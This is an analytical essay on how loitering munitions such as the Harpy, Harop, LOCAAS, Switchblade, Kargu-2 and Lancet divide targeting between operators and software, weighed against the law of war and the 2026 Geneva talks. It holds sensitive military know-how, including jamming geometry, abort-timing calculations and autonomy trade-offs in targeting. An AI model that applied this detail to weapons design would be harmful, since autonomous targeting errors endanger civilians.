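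IAI also writes that the Mini Harpy is capable of "automatic search and engagement" of targets "of all types". This is more likely loose marketing than a claim that the weapon can use its camera to identify vehicles that send out no signal, which would require recognition software. The same brochure lists "Man in the Loop" as a way to avoid collateral damage, and Watts and Bode note that IAI's promotional video shows an operator who has to authorise strikes. IAI has not published enough to settle the question.

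### A change in one weapon

The phrase "turn from full autonomy" fits the Harop better if its designers replaced the Harpy's radar seeker, which could choose a target unaided, with one that needed a person. If they kept both, the Harop was a Harpy with an added operator-controlled mode rather than a turn from full autonomy.

The phrase doesn't fit IAI's range as a whole, because the company divided the two modes between products and later offered them together.

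| Weapon | Unveiled | Seeker | Who or what selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | 2009 | EO/IR, on the best evidence | Operator |
| Harpy NG | 2016 | Anti-radiation | Onboard computer, by rules set before launch |
| Mini Harpy | 2019 | Both | Operator or onboard computer |

IAI lets software choose targets that can be identified by their signals, but relies on a person to choose targets that must be recognised in an image. We would expect this division if the limits of recognition software were the main reason the Harop has an operator.

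The Mini Harpy complicates this explanation because its operator can also check radars that the software has already recognised. In those cases the operator looks at what else the warhead would hit rather than identifying the target. IAI evidently thinks some customers want that check and others will prefer to do without it.

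## Law, rules of engagement and the autonomous munitions that were cancelled

The law of war requires attackers to consider what else a warhead will hit, so legal concern could explain why the Harop has an operator. However, the trade press accounts of its origins quote nobody from IAI or the Israeli government giving that reason. The United States, Germany and Britain all worked on loitering munitions that could have chosen their own targets, but none of the three countries put one into service. If lawyers or commanders stopped those weapons because of their autonomy, IAI may have met the same resistance.

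### How LOCAAS was to find its targets

The best-documented of these weapons is the American Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). In December 1998 the US Air Force Research Laboratory gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth about $33 million for a jet-powered version. *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, a 1999 page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a munition of 41 to 45 kg that could fly for half an hour. A B-2 bomber could carry 192 of them.

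The seeker was a laser radar, which sends out pulses of light and times their reflections to measure the distance to each point on the ground. These distances make a three-dimensional picture, and software compared its shapes with a catalogue of targets. This is easier than recognising an object in a camera image, because a launcher's measured length and height don't change with the light or the season. The software also chose the aiming point and how the warhead would explode, for example by forming a metal rod against heavy armour or fragments against softer targets. The designers wanted it to discriminate "between targets and non-combatants" as well as between types of vehicle.

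In a 2007 history of guided weapons for CSBA, an American defence think tank, the analyst Barry Watts says the goal was for each munition to search 50 square kilometres with few false targets. He judges that the recognition software was "surprisingly successful". This counts against the engineering explanation for why the Harop has an operator, which depends on such software having been too poor to trust.

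However, a handful of successful flights can't show that a weapon like this is safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software mistakes something harmless for a target once in every 1,000 square kilometres. Five test flights of 50 square kilometres each would then have a 78 per cent chance of producing no mistakes. A B-2's full load, searching 9,600 square kilometres, would attack nine or ten harmless objects if the munitions found no real targets first. A weapon could therefore pass its flight tests and still worry the people who would have to use it. The programme also planned to spend months flying the seeker on an aircraft over different landscapes, which would have given a better estimate of the real error rate.

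### A datalink for an autonomous weapon

LOCAAS was originally meant to search for, identify and attack targets without human help. According to the CSBA history, the Air Force then insisted on a datalink so that a person could stay in the loop. It had grown used to laser-guided bombs, which let the crew spare a target by switching off the laser while the bomb is falling. The fall usually lasts less than 30 seconds, about as long as a Harop's dive.

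On 21 October 2005 a LOCAAS flew for about 15 minutes over a test range in Florida with the link working. SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) reports that an Air Force operator used a laptop to redirect it by commercial satellite to a moving vehicle elsewhere on the range. The operator could also order it to break off or abort.

Lockheed Martin called this "operator-in-the-loop", but the operator had less information than the Harop's operator has. The laptop displayed a map with the weapon's status and the positions of the targets it had detected, and the article mentions no video. Someone looking at a map can keep a munition away from a village, but can't see whether a supposed launcher is actually a timber lorry. The article also doesn't state whether the munition would have waited for an order before attacking a target it had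 found itself.

The datalink had uses besides restraint. *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006) describes an operator controlling several munitions at once and using them for surveillance. As with the Harop, it is impossible to tell from the datalink alone whether the customer wanted more control or just a more useful weapon.

### Why the Air Force dropped LOCAAS

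The CSBA history, written when the Air Force seemed ready to let the LOCAAS program end, blames the "cultural reluctance" of senior officers to accept a truly autonomous weapon. Its main evidence is the demand for a datalink, and it also mentions fear of a robot "running amok". It does not attribute the reluctance to the law of war.

Lack of operator control probably does not fully explain why the Air Force dropped LOCAAS. By late 2005 the weapon had the link that the Air Force had demanded, and an operator could abort its attack. If control had been the only objection, the Air Force should have become keener on the weapon. Officers may have doubted that one person could supervise dozens of munitions, or had other reasons to drop it.

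Cost is the most obvious explanation for the cancellation of LOCAAS. The target price was $33,000 per munition in 1998 dollars, or roughly $40,000 in 2005 dollars. In late 2005, Lockheed Martin's programme manager estimated a price of about $75,000, even with an order of 50,000 instead of the original 12,000, which would normally lower the price. The Air Force was by then buying the Small Diameter Bomb, a satellite-guided weapon with a target price of around $30,000. The bomb couldn't search for launchers, but it worked, and in 1998 the Air Force had planned to combine it with LOCAAS in a single programme. Barry Watts knew these figures and still considered LOCAAS a bargain compared with a cruise missile.

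Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* confirms the cancellation, but its summary gives no reason. Reluctance about autonomy probably contributed, since the Air Force had paid to make the munition less autonomous, but it is hard to say how much.

### SIPRI's explanation and its source

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that controversy over autonomous targeting was "a key reason" four programmes ended, along with technical trouble and cost. The four were LOCAAS, a US Army project, Germany's Taifun/TARES and Britain's BLADE (Battlefield Loitering Artillery Direct Effect). They add that the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

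They cite only one source for that reluctance, the page of the CSBA history that discusses LOCAAS. The history also covers the Army's loitering missile, which was close to a version of LOCAAS. It treats the Army's decision to cancel that missile as further evidence of cultural resistance to autonomous weapons, and concludes that this resistance appeared to be affecting decisions in both services. But it infers the Army's motive from the cancellation itself, and accepts that cost may have contributed. The history is therefore reasonable evidence for the claim about LOCAAS and weaker evidence for the claim about the Army missile, and it does not support the claim about the German and British programmes.

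The history of Taifun/TARES suggests that concern about autonomous targeting may have influenced Germany. It first paid for a munition with recognition software, then gave it up and paid IAI to adapt the operator-controlled Harop. Germany could also have switched because the software didn't work. Boulanin and Verbruggen give no details of the German decision, and they do little more than name BLADE. Britain also cancelled Fire Shadow, which had an operator throughout, so the end of a British munition programme is poor evidence of unease about autonomy.

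A page later, Boulanin and Verbruggen write more cautiously that autonomy was "reportedly" part of the reason for the cancellations, and they suggest further study of the debate. They list institutional resistance, such as officers' distrust of machines, separately from legal obstacles. The Air Force's attitude to LOCAAS fits institutional resistance much better than it fits a legal obstacle.

### The law that already applied

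No treaty deals specifically with loitering munitions, but the general rules on attacks apply to them as they do to artillery and bombs. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest statement of these rules:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at military objectives and fighters, never at civilians or civilian property.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
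- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low.
- **Cancelling or suspending:** they must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that the law specially protects it, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Israel has not joined the Protocol, and neither have India, Turkey and Azerbaijan, which all acquired the Harop. Germany and Britain have joined it. But the core of these rules is also customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel accepts that distinction, proportionality and precautions bind it as customary law, even if it disputes some of the Protocol's wording. Its Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality on that basis in a 2006 judgment on targeted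 killings. Israeli officials therefore had legal reasons to care about bystanders while IAI was developing the Harop, although the judgment came about six years after IAI's first known plan for a Harpy with a camera and a datalink.

### What an abort function adds

Suppose a Harop's operator has ordered an attack on a missile launcher and then sees a bus pull up beside it. If the expected harm to the passengers would be excessive, the operator must call off the attack. The abort function makes this possible until the last few seconds. It also serves the principle of distinction, because the operator can abort if the supposed launcher turns out, at closer range, to be a lorry.

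The camera is as important as the abort command because it lets the operator verify the target before the attack and notice changes during it. A crew that could only recall a Harpy by radio would learn nothing new about the target and would seldom have a reason to abort.

However, the law does not require every weapon to have an abort function. A gun crew cannot recall a shell, but states do not regard artillery as unlawful for that reason. The duty to cancel applies when facts become apparent and someone can still act on them. By adding a camera and a link, IAI created more occasions on which the duty applies. A Harop operator who sees the bus, which a Harpy crew would never know about, may break the law by doing nothing.

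Despite that ignorance, the Harpy's crew must still follow the other rules. They have to take their precautions before launch, by choosing an area and a time in which an attack on any radar of the programmed types would be acceptable. Their checks become less reliable the longer the munition loiters. A shell lands within a minute or two, but a Harpy NG may attack nine hours after launch, when a mobile radar may have moved and people may have come home from work.

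The duty to choose suitable weapons may also matter to an army that owns both the Harpy and the Harop. If a Harop could destroy a radar in a town equally well, with an operator watching through its camera, the army's commander would have trouble justifying the use of a Harpy. This gives a buyer a legal reason to want the Harop, but it does not make the Harpy unlawful.

### Rules on autonomy came later

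Governments began to regulate autonomous weapons only after IAI had designed the Harop.

| Year | Loitering munitions | Rules on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | Cutlass, then a planned Harpy with a camera and datalink | No specific rules |
| 2005 | White Hawk offered to Britain; LOCAAS flown with an operator | No specific rules |
| 2009 | Harop unveiled | No specific rules |
| 2012 | Harop already on sale | First US directive |
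| 2014 | Harop already on sale | First UN expert meeting |
| 2016–2017 | Harpy NG unveiled | UN talks move to a formal expert group |
| 2026 | Harpy and Harop both on sale | States agree to draft an instrument |

IAI showed the design in 2009, so neither the American directive of 2012 nor the UN talks can have caused it. The directive could have influenced later versions, or how IAI describes them. Its current text, dated 25 January 2023, defines an operator as a person, so the judgement it reserves to the operator must be human, as Sari (2026) points out.

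The older rules could still have influenced the design. Distinction and proportionality already applied in 1999, and an engineer or an air force lawyer could have worried about a camera-guided Harpy without any directive on autonomy. But this chronology is evidence against accounts that present the Harop as a response to the campaign against "killer robots", which gathered strength only after 2009.

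### Legal duty, orders and advertising

Rules of engagement can be a stronger reason to have an operator than the law, because they can forbid attacks that the law allows. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* quotes a passage from the American directive that lists these rules separately from the law of war.

According to the CSBA history, the rules in Afghanistan in late 2001, for example, required the US defence secretary to approve strikes on most targets that appeared unexpectedly, which sometimes caused long delays. A weapon that picks its own targets can't comply with such a rule, but a Harop's operator can watch a target while someone asks for permission. This is a reason to want operator control even if autonomous attack is lawful.

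MBDA cited rules of engagement as its reason for giving Fire Shadow an operator, but IAI made no comparable statement about the Harop's design. In 2009 IAI did offer an abort function "to avoid collateral damage", in the words of Defense Update's report from the Paris Air Show. Collateral damage means incidental harm to civilians or their property. A customer may want to limit it because the law forbids excessive harm, because its own orders are stricter than the law, or because civilian deaths hurt a campaign and a government's reputation.

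Defense Update also describes the 23 kg warhead as big enough to do significant damage "while limiting collateral damage". A small warhead also saves weight, so limiting collateral damage need not be the reason for its size. The phrase could describe almost any precise weapon, and it is better evidence of what IAI thought buyers wanted to hear than of its engineers' reasons. But the same report presents the Harop as a weapon for urban warfare and counter-terrorism, so IAI was selling it for places where bystanders are common and an operator would be most useful, both legally and politically.

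The legal and engineering reasons for adding an operator are also hard to separate. If software often mistakes lorries for launchers, an army that lets it attack unsupervised in an inhabited area will waste munitions and probably violate the rule of distinction. An engineer who added an operator to prevent those mistakes would also solve the legal problem, perhaps without consulting a lawyer. The two reasons are easiest to separate in the case of LOCAAS, because its software seemed to work. The Air Force still wanted an operator, and its recorded motive was distrust of the machine.

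### Why radars might be different

The best evidence against a legal motive is that IAI still sells the Harpy as "fully autonomous" and brought out the Harpy NG in 2016. Both facts would be hard to explain if IAI or the Israeli government had concluded that the law required an operator. *Out of the loop*, a law journal article, also supports the view that the law does not require one. It argues that some conceivable autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, but that others become unlawful only if their users break the rules on attacks.

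A defender of the legal explanation can reply that radars are a special case. An air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature, whereas a truck becomes one only through its use, which may not be clear from its appearance. Compiling a library of military radar signals therefore makes much of the distinction between military and civilian targets in advance. So IAI could have judged a radar-homing weapon acceptable without an operator but a camera-guided one unacceptable.

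The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recognises a similar difference. It writes in a March paper (ICRC, 2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It is concerned that states are loosening these limits. Bode and Watts likewise recommend restricting such weapons to targets that are military by nature, keeping them out of populated areas, and limiting how long they can operate and how large an area they can cover. A Harpy over an empty desert might meet those conditions if its user kept the flight short.

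Between the wars of 1991 and 2003, however, Iraq placed some of its air defences next to mosques and schools. According to the CSBA history, coalition aircraft sometimes attacked them with laser-guided bombs filled with concrete instead of explosive, because even a 500-pound bomb would have done too much damage nearby. A Harpy in the same area would have correctly recognised the radar and dived on it with a live warhead. Restricting the weapon to radars therefore addresses distinction, but whoever chooses the search area must still judge proportionality.

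The reply makes a legal motive possible but provides no evidence for one. The legal and engineering explanations both predict that software would choose radars and people would choose everything else, so IAI's product range doesn't show which is right. The engineering explanation has better support because the technical problem is well documented, while evidence of a legal motive would have to come from an internal legal review or a statement from someone involved. The evidence that rules of engagement played a part is stronger, but it comes from Britain.

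### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments still disagree about whether existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. They have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. On 21 November 2026 its members agreed to start developing an international instrument on these weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

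Most participating governments argued that the laws of war did not anticipate automated targeting decisions. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. Russia maintained that existing law already covers the technology, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the final text has states "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead.

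The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which it had recommended in a paper for the talks (ICRC, 2025).

The UN guidance that JURIST cites defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The Harpy fits that definition, but a Harop does not when its operator picks the target. The November decision leaves open whether the new instrument will make an exception for weapons that attack only radars. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties, including Israel, can block the experts' text.

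## 2010 to 2026: how later loitering munitions divide the work between operator and machine

By 2023 companies in as many as 24 countries were making loitering munitions, according to earlier research that Bode and Watts cite. Many of the newer designs are much smaller than the Harop. The American Switchblade 300 weighs 2.5 kg and fits in a backpack, while a Harop weighs 135 kg and needs a truck or ship to carry its launcher. Most of their operators still do a similar job to the Harop's operator. They find a target on video, order the attack and watch the dive.

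The table compares the Harop with seven later weapons. Most entries come from Watts and Bode, who relied heavily on brochures and press releases, so the table describes what manufacturers offered at the start of 2023, not what crews do in combat.

| Weapon | Sensor | Link | Who selects the target | When an attack can be stopped | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop (Israel) | EO/IR | Video, about 200 km | Operator | Until seconds before impact | No information |
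| Switchblade 300 (US) | Camera | Video, 10 km | Operator | During the attack | No information |
| Hero-120 (Israel) | EO/IR | Video, 40 km | Operator | During the attack | No information |
| SkyStriker (Israel) | EO/IR | Video, 100 km | Operator | Until two seconds before impact | No information |
| Orbiter 1K (Israel) | EO/IR | Video, 100 km | Operator; "shoot and forget" mode reported | During the attack | Unclear |
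| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | EO/IR; radio receiver reported | Video, 5–10 km | Operator, by the maker's later account | During the attack | Disputed |
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Camera | Video, 40 km | Operator; maker also claims autonomous search | No abort function listed | Unclear |
| Chien Hsiang (Taiwan) | Anti-radiation; EO/IR reported | No information | Probably the onboard computer | When the radar goes silent | Radar homing needs no link |

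The distances are the weapons' published ranges. Radio range, rather than battery life, probably limits the smallest weapons, since an extra antenna doubles the Kargu-2's range from 5 to 10 km.

The last column is nearly empty because Watts and Bode's catalogue has no heading for link failure. This gap matters more now than in 2023 because jamming has become the main argument for giving these weapons more autonomy.

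### Switchblade and Hero

The Switchblade 300 reached American troops in Afghanistan in 2012. Its operator marks a target on the control screen and arms the weapon, which then follows the target, even if it moves, and dives on it. If a civilian walks into the area, the operator can call off the attack.

This is the Harop's procedure on a much smaller scale, which makes control easier. A Switchblade flies for about 15 minutes, so little can change between launch and attack. It also avoids most of the Harop's problem of losing contact below the horizon. By the same line-of-sight formula, an operator with an antenna 2 m above flat ground can keep in contact with a munition 10 km away until it descends to about a metre above the ground. Hills, trees and buildings will often break the link sooner.

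UVision, an Israeli company, makes the Hero loitering munitions in partnership with RWM Italia, according to Army Technology's *Hero Family of Loitering Munition Systems*. The Hero-120, which the US Marine Corps selected in 2021, weighs 12 kg, flies for an hour and carries a warhead that can destroy armoured vehicles. After an abort, it can circle, attack again or fly to a recovery area. If that area is within reach, the operator can reject a doubtful target late in the flight and still recover the weapon, which a Harop's operator cannot do.

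Manufacturers of later loitering munitions use "autonomous" as confusingly as IAI does in its brochures. UVision advertised that the smaller Hero-30 could operate autonomously, semi-autonomously or manually, then said in a 2022 brochure with the German company Rheinmetall that every attack "requires manual control". Elbit Systems, another Israeli company, calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but refers in the same sentence to "operator-designated targets". The Polish Warmate has a "fully autonomous attack mode", but only for a target that someone has already selected. In each case the machine flies the dive onto a target that a person has chosen. Bode and Watts quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz making the same point about the industry in general.

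### SkyStriker's two seconds

Elbit said in 2018 that a SkyStriker's operator can call off an attack up to two seconds before impact, while IAI gives the Harop's limit only as "seconds".

Whether two seconds is enough depends on the dive. A munition needs time to turn away from the ground, and the latest moment at which it can begin is

t = (v ÷ a) × tan(θ ÷ 2)

where t is the time left before impact, v the speed, a the sideways acceleration and θ the angle of the dive below the horizontal. Assume, as for the Harop, that the weapon can manage three times the acceleration of gravity. In a vertical dive, it could then pull out with two seconds left only if it were flying at less than about 210 km/h. At 45 degrees, it could be flying at 510 km/h. Elbit's figure is therefore believable for a moderate dive but not for a fast vertical one, unless "abort" includes steering the weapon into empty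 ground nearby.

The operator also has to act before the final two seconds begin. If reaction and transmission take three seconds, as in the Harop example, a bus that appears in the last five seconds appears too late for the operator to respond. At its full range of 100 km, with a 10 m mast and no relay, the SkyStriker would also drop below the horizon, like the Harop, and lose its link before the two-second point.

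### The Orbiter 1K and the Kargu-2

Boulanin and Verbruggen included the Orbiter 1K in their 2017 list of four operational types that could find and attack targets by themselves. It has no radar receiver, so it would have to recognise targets in a camera image to do this.

The Orbiter 1K may have an autonomous attack mode, but the evidence is thin and much weaker than for the Harpy. Watts and Bode quote a press description of a "shoot and forget" mode, in which the operator can bring the weapon home if it does not detect its "planned target". Somebody presumably chose that target before launch, but the phrase could mean either a particular vehicle at a known place or anything that fits a description. Another account in the catalogue has an operator flying the weapon or watching its video throughout the mission. Aeronautics, the manufacturer, advertises autonomous flight and an abort function.

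The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has already attacked people concerns the Kargu-2, a 7 kg Turkish quadcopter. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reporting on the civil war in Libya suggested that forces allied to the government in Tripoli may have used Kargu-2s against retreating fighters a year earlier, without immediate human supervision. The panel wrote that the weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator.

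STM, the manufacturer, denied it. That June, its chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said the Kargu-2 was "not capable of launching fully autonomous attacks" and that its autonomy was mostly for navigation. But STM had previously advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and a 2018 company video showed the weapon using target-detection software to identify and attack a parked pickup truck. After the UN report, references to an autonomous mode and to machine learning disappeared from STM's advertising, and the company began to emphasise that an operator controls every strike.

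STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the weapon's autonomy in 2018 and a reputational reason to play it down in 2021, so neither version is reliable on its own. The same 2018 video describes "fire-and-forget" attacks on coordinates that a user enters. If that was the autonomous mode, a person still chose the place to hit. The panel's claim is also open to doubt, because a weapon that can attack without a link may still have had one, and wreckage does not show which mode the crew used. Bode and Watts cite the analyst Zachary Kallenborn on how hard it is to verify autonomous use. An autonomous attack in Libya is therefore possible but not established.

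### Lancet

Russia's Lancet-3 has been one of the most heavily used loitering munitions in Ukraine. Its maker, ZALA Aero, says it can locate and strike a target autonomously, and ZALA's parent company, Rostec, calls it "highly autonomous". The weapon also sends live video to an operator, who can inspect the target before the strike. According to Watts and Bode, it can fly to satellite coordinates, follow an operator's steering or combine the two. They add that its targeting software seems to have been designed mainly for stationary objects.

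A Lancet can also receive target information from a reconnaissance drone such as the Orlan-10, an arrangement much like the one in Germany's 2011 trials with the Harop. If another aircraft has already found a howitzer, the munition does not need to search for it, so the claim that it can search by itself matters less to the user. The claim also becomes harder to check from strike videos, because a Lancet diving on a howitzer looks the same whether a person or a computer found the target.

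### Chien Hsiang and the North Korean lookalike

Taiwan's Chien Hsiang hunts radars, as the Harpy does. The press has called it a near-copy of the Harpy, although officials at the state institute that developed it call the resemblance "coincidental". Analysts think it can probably attack a matching signal without direct human supervision, and like the Harpy it breaks off if the radar goes silent.

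The Chien Hsiang has an endurance of five hours and a published range of 1,000 km, far beyond the reach of a direct link. Taiwan would need satellites or relays to put a person in charge of each attack, while a radar seeker can work without either. One source also lists a camera, but a camera alone would not mean that an operator sees its images.

Taiwan's developers planned to build 104 of the munitions by 2025. Taiwan began the project long after the Harop went on sale, so operator control had not replaced the older autonomous method.

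North Korea has gone further in imitating the Harop's appearance. In August 2024 its state media published photographs of a weapons test that included a munition very like the Harop and another with X-shaped wings like the Lancet's. Analysts cannot infer the control mode from the shape, because the Harop and the autonomous Harpy NG have matching outlines. The North Korean munition could contain either kind of seeker, or only a satellite receiver that guides it to fixed coordinates. To find out, an outside analyst would need to examine the seeker, antennas and software, or at least see the control station in use.

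### Did the Harop set the pattern?

The Harop was one of several early loitering munitions designed to involve an operator. Britain was already developing Fire Shadow with an operator when IAI unveiled the Harop in 2009, and the US Air Force had flown LOCAAS with a datalink in 2005. Watts and Bode trace the Switchblade to two American programmes, one for a drone fired from a gun and another for a small reconnaissance weapon, neither of which depended on the Harop.

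Many of the small weapons also have an operator in the loop because they were developed from surveillance drones. IAI added a camera and a link to a munition that chose its own targets, whereas Aeronautics added a warhead to the Orbiter 2, an unarmed surveillance drone. A surveillance drone already has a camera, a link and somebody watching the picture, so its designers would have had to do extra work to remove the operator. The two kinds of aircraft are closely related; AeroVironment's Blackwing, for example, is essentially a Switchblade with extra batteries in place of the warhead.

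The case for the Harop's influence is strongest for other Israeli companies. Elbit, UVision and Aeronautics must have known the weapon well, and Azerbaijan bought from both IAI and its competitors. The Harop may also have influenced South Korea, a Harpy customer. In 2011 Korea Aerospace Industries began work on the Devil Killer, a 25 kg munition that never found a buyer. Its operator would identify a target through the camera and then start a manual or automatic strike. These links make imitation plausible, but no designer is on record as having copied the Harop's operator controls.

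Shared engineering reasons explain more of the resemblance between the Harop and later loitering munitions than the Harop's influence does. The reasons for having an operator control the Harop through its camera applied to any cheap camera-guided weapon of about 2010, so designers would tend to arrive at the same solution independently.

### The 2023 survey

Watts and Bode's catalogue and its accompanying report are the fullest public attempt to find out how common this solution had become. Watts and Bode covered 24 weapons from ten countries, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. They chose weapons from established producer countries and from newer ones such as Turkey and Poland, weapons that had seen combat, and a few that never entered service.

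They used documents from manufacturers and defence ministries where they could, then filled gaps with trade journalism, earlier databases and social media posts. Native speakers helped them with Chinese and Russian sources. For each weapon, they recorded the evidence on autonomous flight, autonomous attack and human control separately, which avoids much of the confusion a single label causes.

All 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts examined appeared to have some automatic navigation. Manufacturers advertised most of them as having a human in the loop, and a majority had an abort function. Fourteen could carry a fragmentation warhead, which is mainly for use against people. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence in only two fielded weapons, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

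"Most" here means most of the models in the catalogue, which is not a random sample and counts each model once, however many units armies have bought. Poland ordered 1,000 Warmates, for example, and nobody ordered the Devil Killer. The survey acknowledges that it could not establish whether crews used the modes that manufacturers advertised, what rules of engagement they followed, or whether two companies meant the same thing by "autonomous".

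They nevertheless argue that automation has already reduced the quality of human judgement in particular attacks, and that control may be becoming "more nominal than meaningful". The catalogue supports part of this. Several weapons have software that could highlight targets for an operator to confirm, and an operator working this way may contribute little. But brochures do not show how carefully operators check a target before approving an attack, so the claim that judgement has got worse rests more on argument than on the survey's data.

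Target selection has also not become steadily more autonomous. The Harpy, the oldest weapon in the catalogue, is among the most autonomous, and a Switchblade operator has far more control over what is hit than a Harpy crew. Bode and Watts could reply that the targets have changed. The Harpy attacks radars, while many of the newer weapons are for use against people, often in towns, where a mistake by the software or a hurried approval is more likely to kill a civilian.

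### Why jamming breaks the link when it matters most

All these camera-guided weapons depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequency. The problem usually gets worse as the munition approaches its target.

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator's transmitter and a jammer next to the target have the same power and similar antennas, a munition 10 km from the operator and 500 m from the jammer receives the jamming (10,000 ÷ 500)², or 400, times as strongly as the operator's commands. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help, but the defender still has the advantage of being close. At 100 km/h, the munition takes 18 seconds to cover those last 500 m, when the operator has the clearest view and the most reason to abort.

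One response is to send less data. AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, has suggested that a future Switchblade could find targets by itself, leaving the operator only to confirm one. That would take a short burst of data, which is easier to get through than continuous video. The operator would still have to approve the attack, but would see much less of what surrounds the target.

Another response to jamming is to replace the radio with a cable. Fibre-optic drones unwind a fibre behind them, so an enemy has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable lets the operator see the picture and steer the drone away until the end of the flight. This is good evidence that jamming does not force armies to give up operator control. But a cable suits a short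 flight towards a known area better than hours of circling, and it would be impractical for a Harop flying 200 km.

### Finishing an attack without the operator

The third response is to let the munition complete the attack by itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of "last mile" autonomy. In one, the weapon makes the final choice of target within limits people set beforehand, as the Harpy does. In the other, autonomy is a backup in case the weapon loses contact with its operator.

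Ukrainian companies have concentrated on the second kind. TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile module" that it says keeps the drone on target after communication is lost, even if the target is moving. In June the Norwegian journalist Valle reported that people still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch (*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, "Jamming is forcing AI drones on Ukraine", 2026). In August an analyst with Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems described growing use of drones that can finish a mission after Russian jamming has cut the link (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, "Even though the Russians are jamming communications", 2026).

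A manufacturer, a reporter and a serving soldier all describe the same practice, so it is probably real and fairly common. Neither their agreement nor a company's promise of "precise targeting" establishes how often the drones hit the right target.

The Harop's tracker can already follow a marked target without the operator's help. The Ukrainian drones are new in that their designers expect the link to fail and have planned for it. The operator still selects the target but can't call off the attack once the link is lost. If a bus then stops beside a targeted truck, nobody sees it and the attack continues. An ordinary fire-and-forget missile has the same limitation, which many armies would consider acceptable.

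The first American directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, set a similar limit. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft to be designed so that, after losing contact, they could attack only targets that an operator had already selected.

Recognition software makes it harder to ensure that only the operator selects targets. If a truck drives behind a building, a simple tracker may lose it, but software trained to recognise trucks can look for it again when it should reappear. If two trucks come out, the software may pick the wrong one, which no person selected. A designer can reduce this risk by limiting how long and how far the weapon may search, and by making it abort when the match is uncertain. These settings, which a buyer may know but the public almost never will, determine how much control the operator has.

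How the software is trained also matters. Wood and colleagues discuss South Korea's Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile whose software can lock on to stationary targets in an emergency without the operator. Its developers trained it on more than 800,000 images, which Wood and colleagues calculate would make less than ten hours of film, and they ask whether that is enough. The question is fair, because the number of images is little guide to how the software copes with a tank under branches or a tractor that resembles one. Running time is a poor measure, though, since 800,000 varied photographs contain much more information than ten hours of film of one road. Bode and Watts recommended in 2023 that states ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions. Such a ban would probably cover the neural networks that now steer drones in Ukraine.

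### Drones that may choose for themselves

Some Russian drones may no longer need an operator to choose their targets. In July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, struck a Ukrainian facility, and its wreckage contained a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Litnarovych (2026) reports this in *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, citing Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, who expects navigation, target acquisition and attack to "become fully autonomous".

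The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio at the end, but weaker evidence that the drone picked its own target. The crew could instead have loaded a building's position and picture before launch, and a camera and computer could have guided the drone to it.

Russia's Geran, a larger attack drone that Russia developed from the Iranian Shahed, already uses a camera in that way for navigation. It can compare the ground below with stored map images to find its way when Ukraine jams satellite signals, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. The drone flies autonomously towards a place that people chose. Watts and Bode left the Shahed out of their catalogue partly because it was doubtful whether it counted as a loitering munition.

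The strongest and most recent claim of autonomy is in Kryzhanivska (2026). The *Ukraine Drone Brief* article draws on an investigation by the Ukrainian news site AIN and the research company Molfar, and reports that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. It adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Such designs would be fully autonomous, like the Harpy, but their software must recognise targets by sight. This does not establish that the drones used against Kyiv chose their own targets. Analysts also suspect that Russia has been flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are easier to shoot down, to train and calibrate such systems.

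Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainians, who are the best-placed witnesses because they have the wreckage, but who are also at war with Russia. It is reasonable to conclude that Russia is working towards autonomous target selection and has fielded some of the parts, but how often its drones select targets in combat is unknown. It is also not obvious that armies generally want autonomous target selection. Valle notes that full autonomy may be technically possible in Ukraine but is hardly desirable militarily. A drone that cannot tell its own side's vehicles from the enemy's endangers the troops who launched it.

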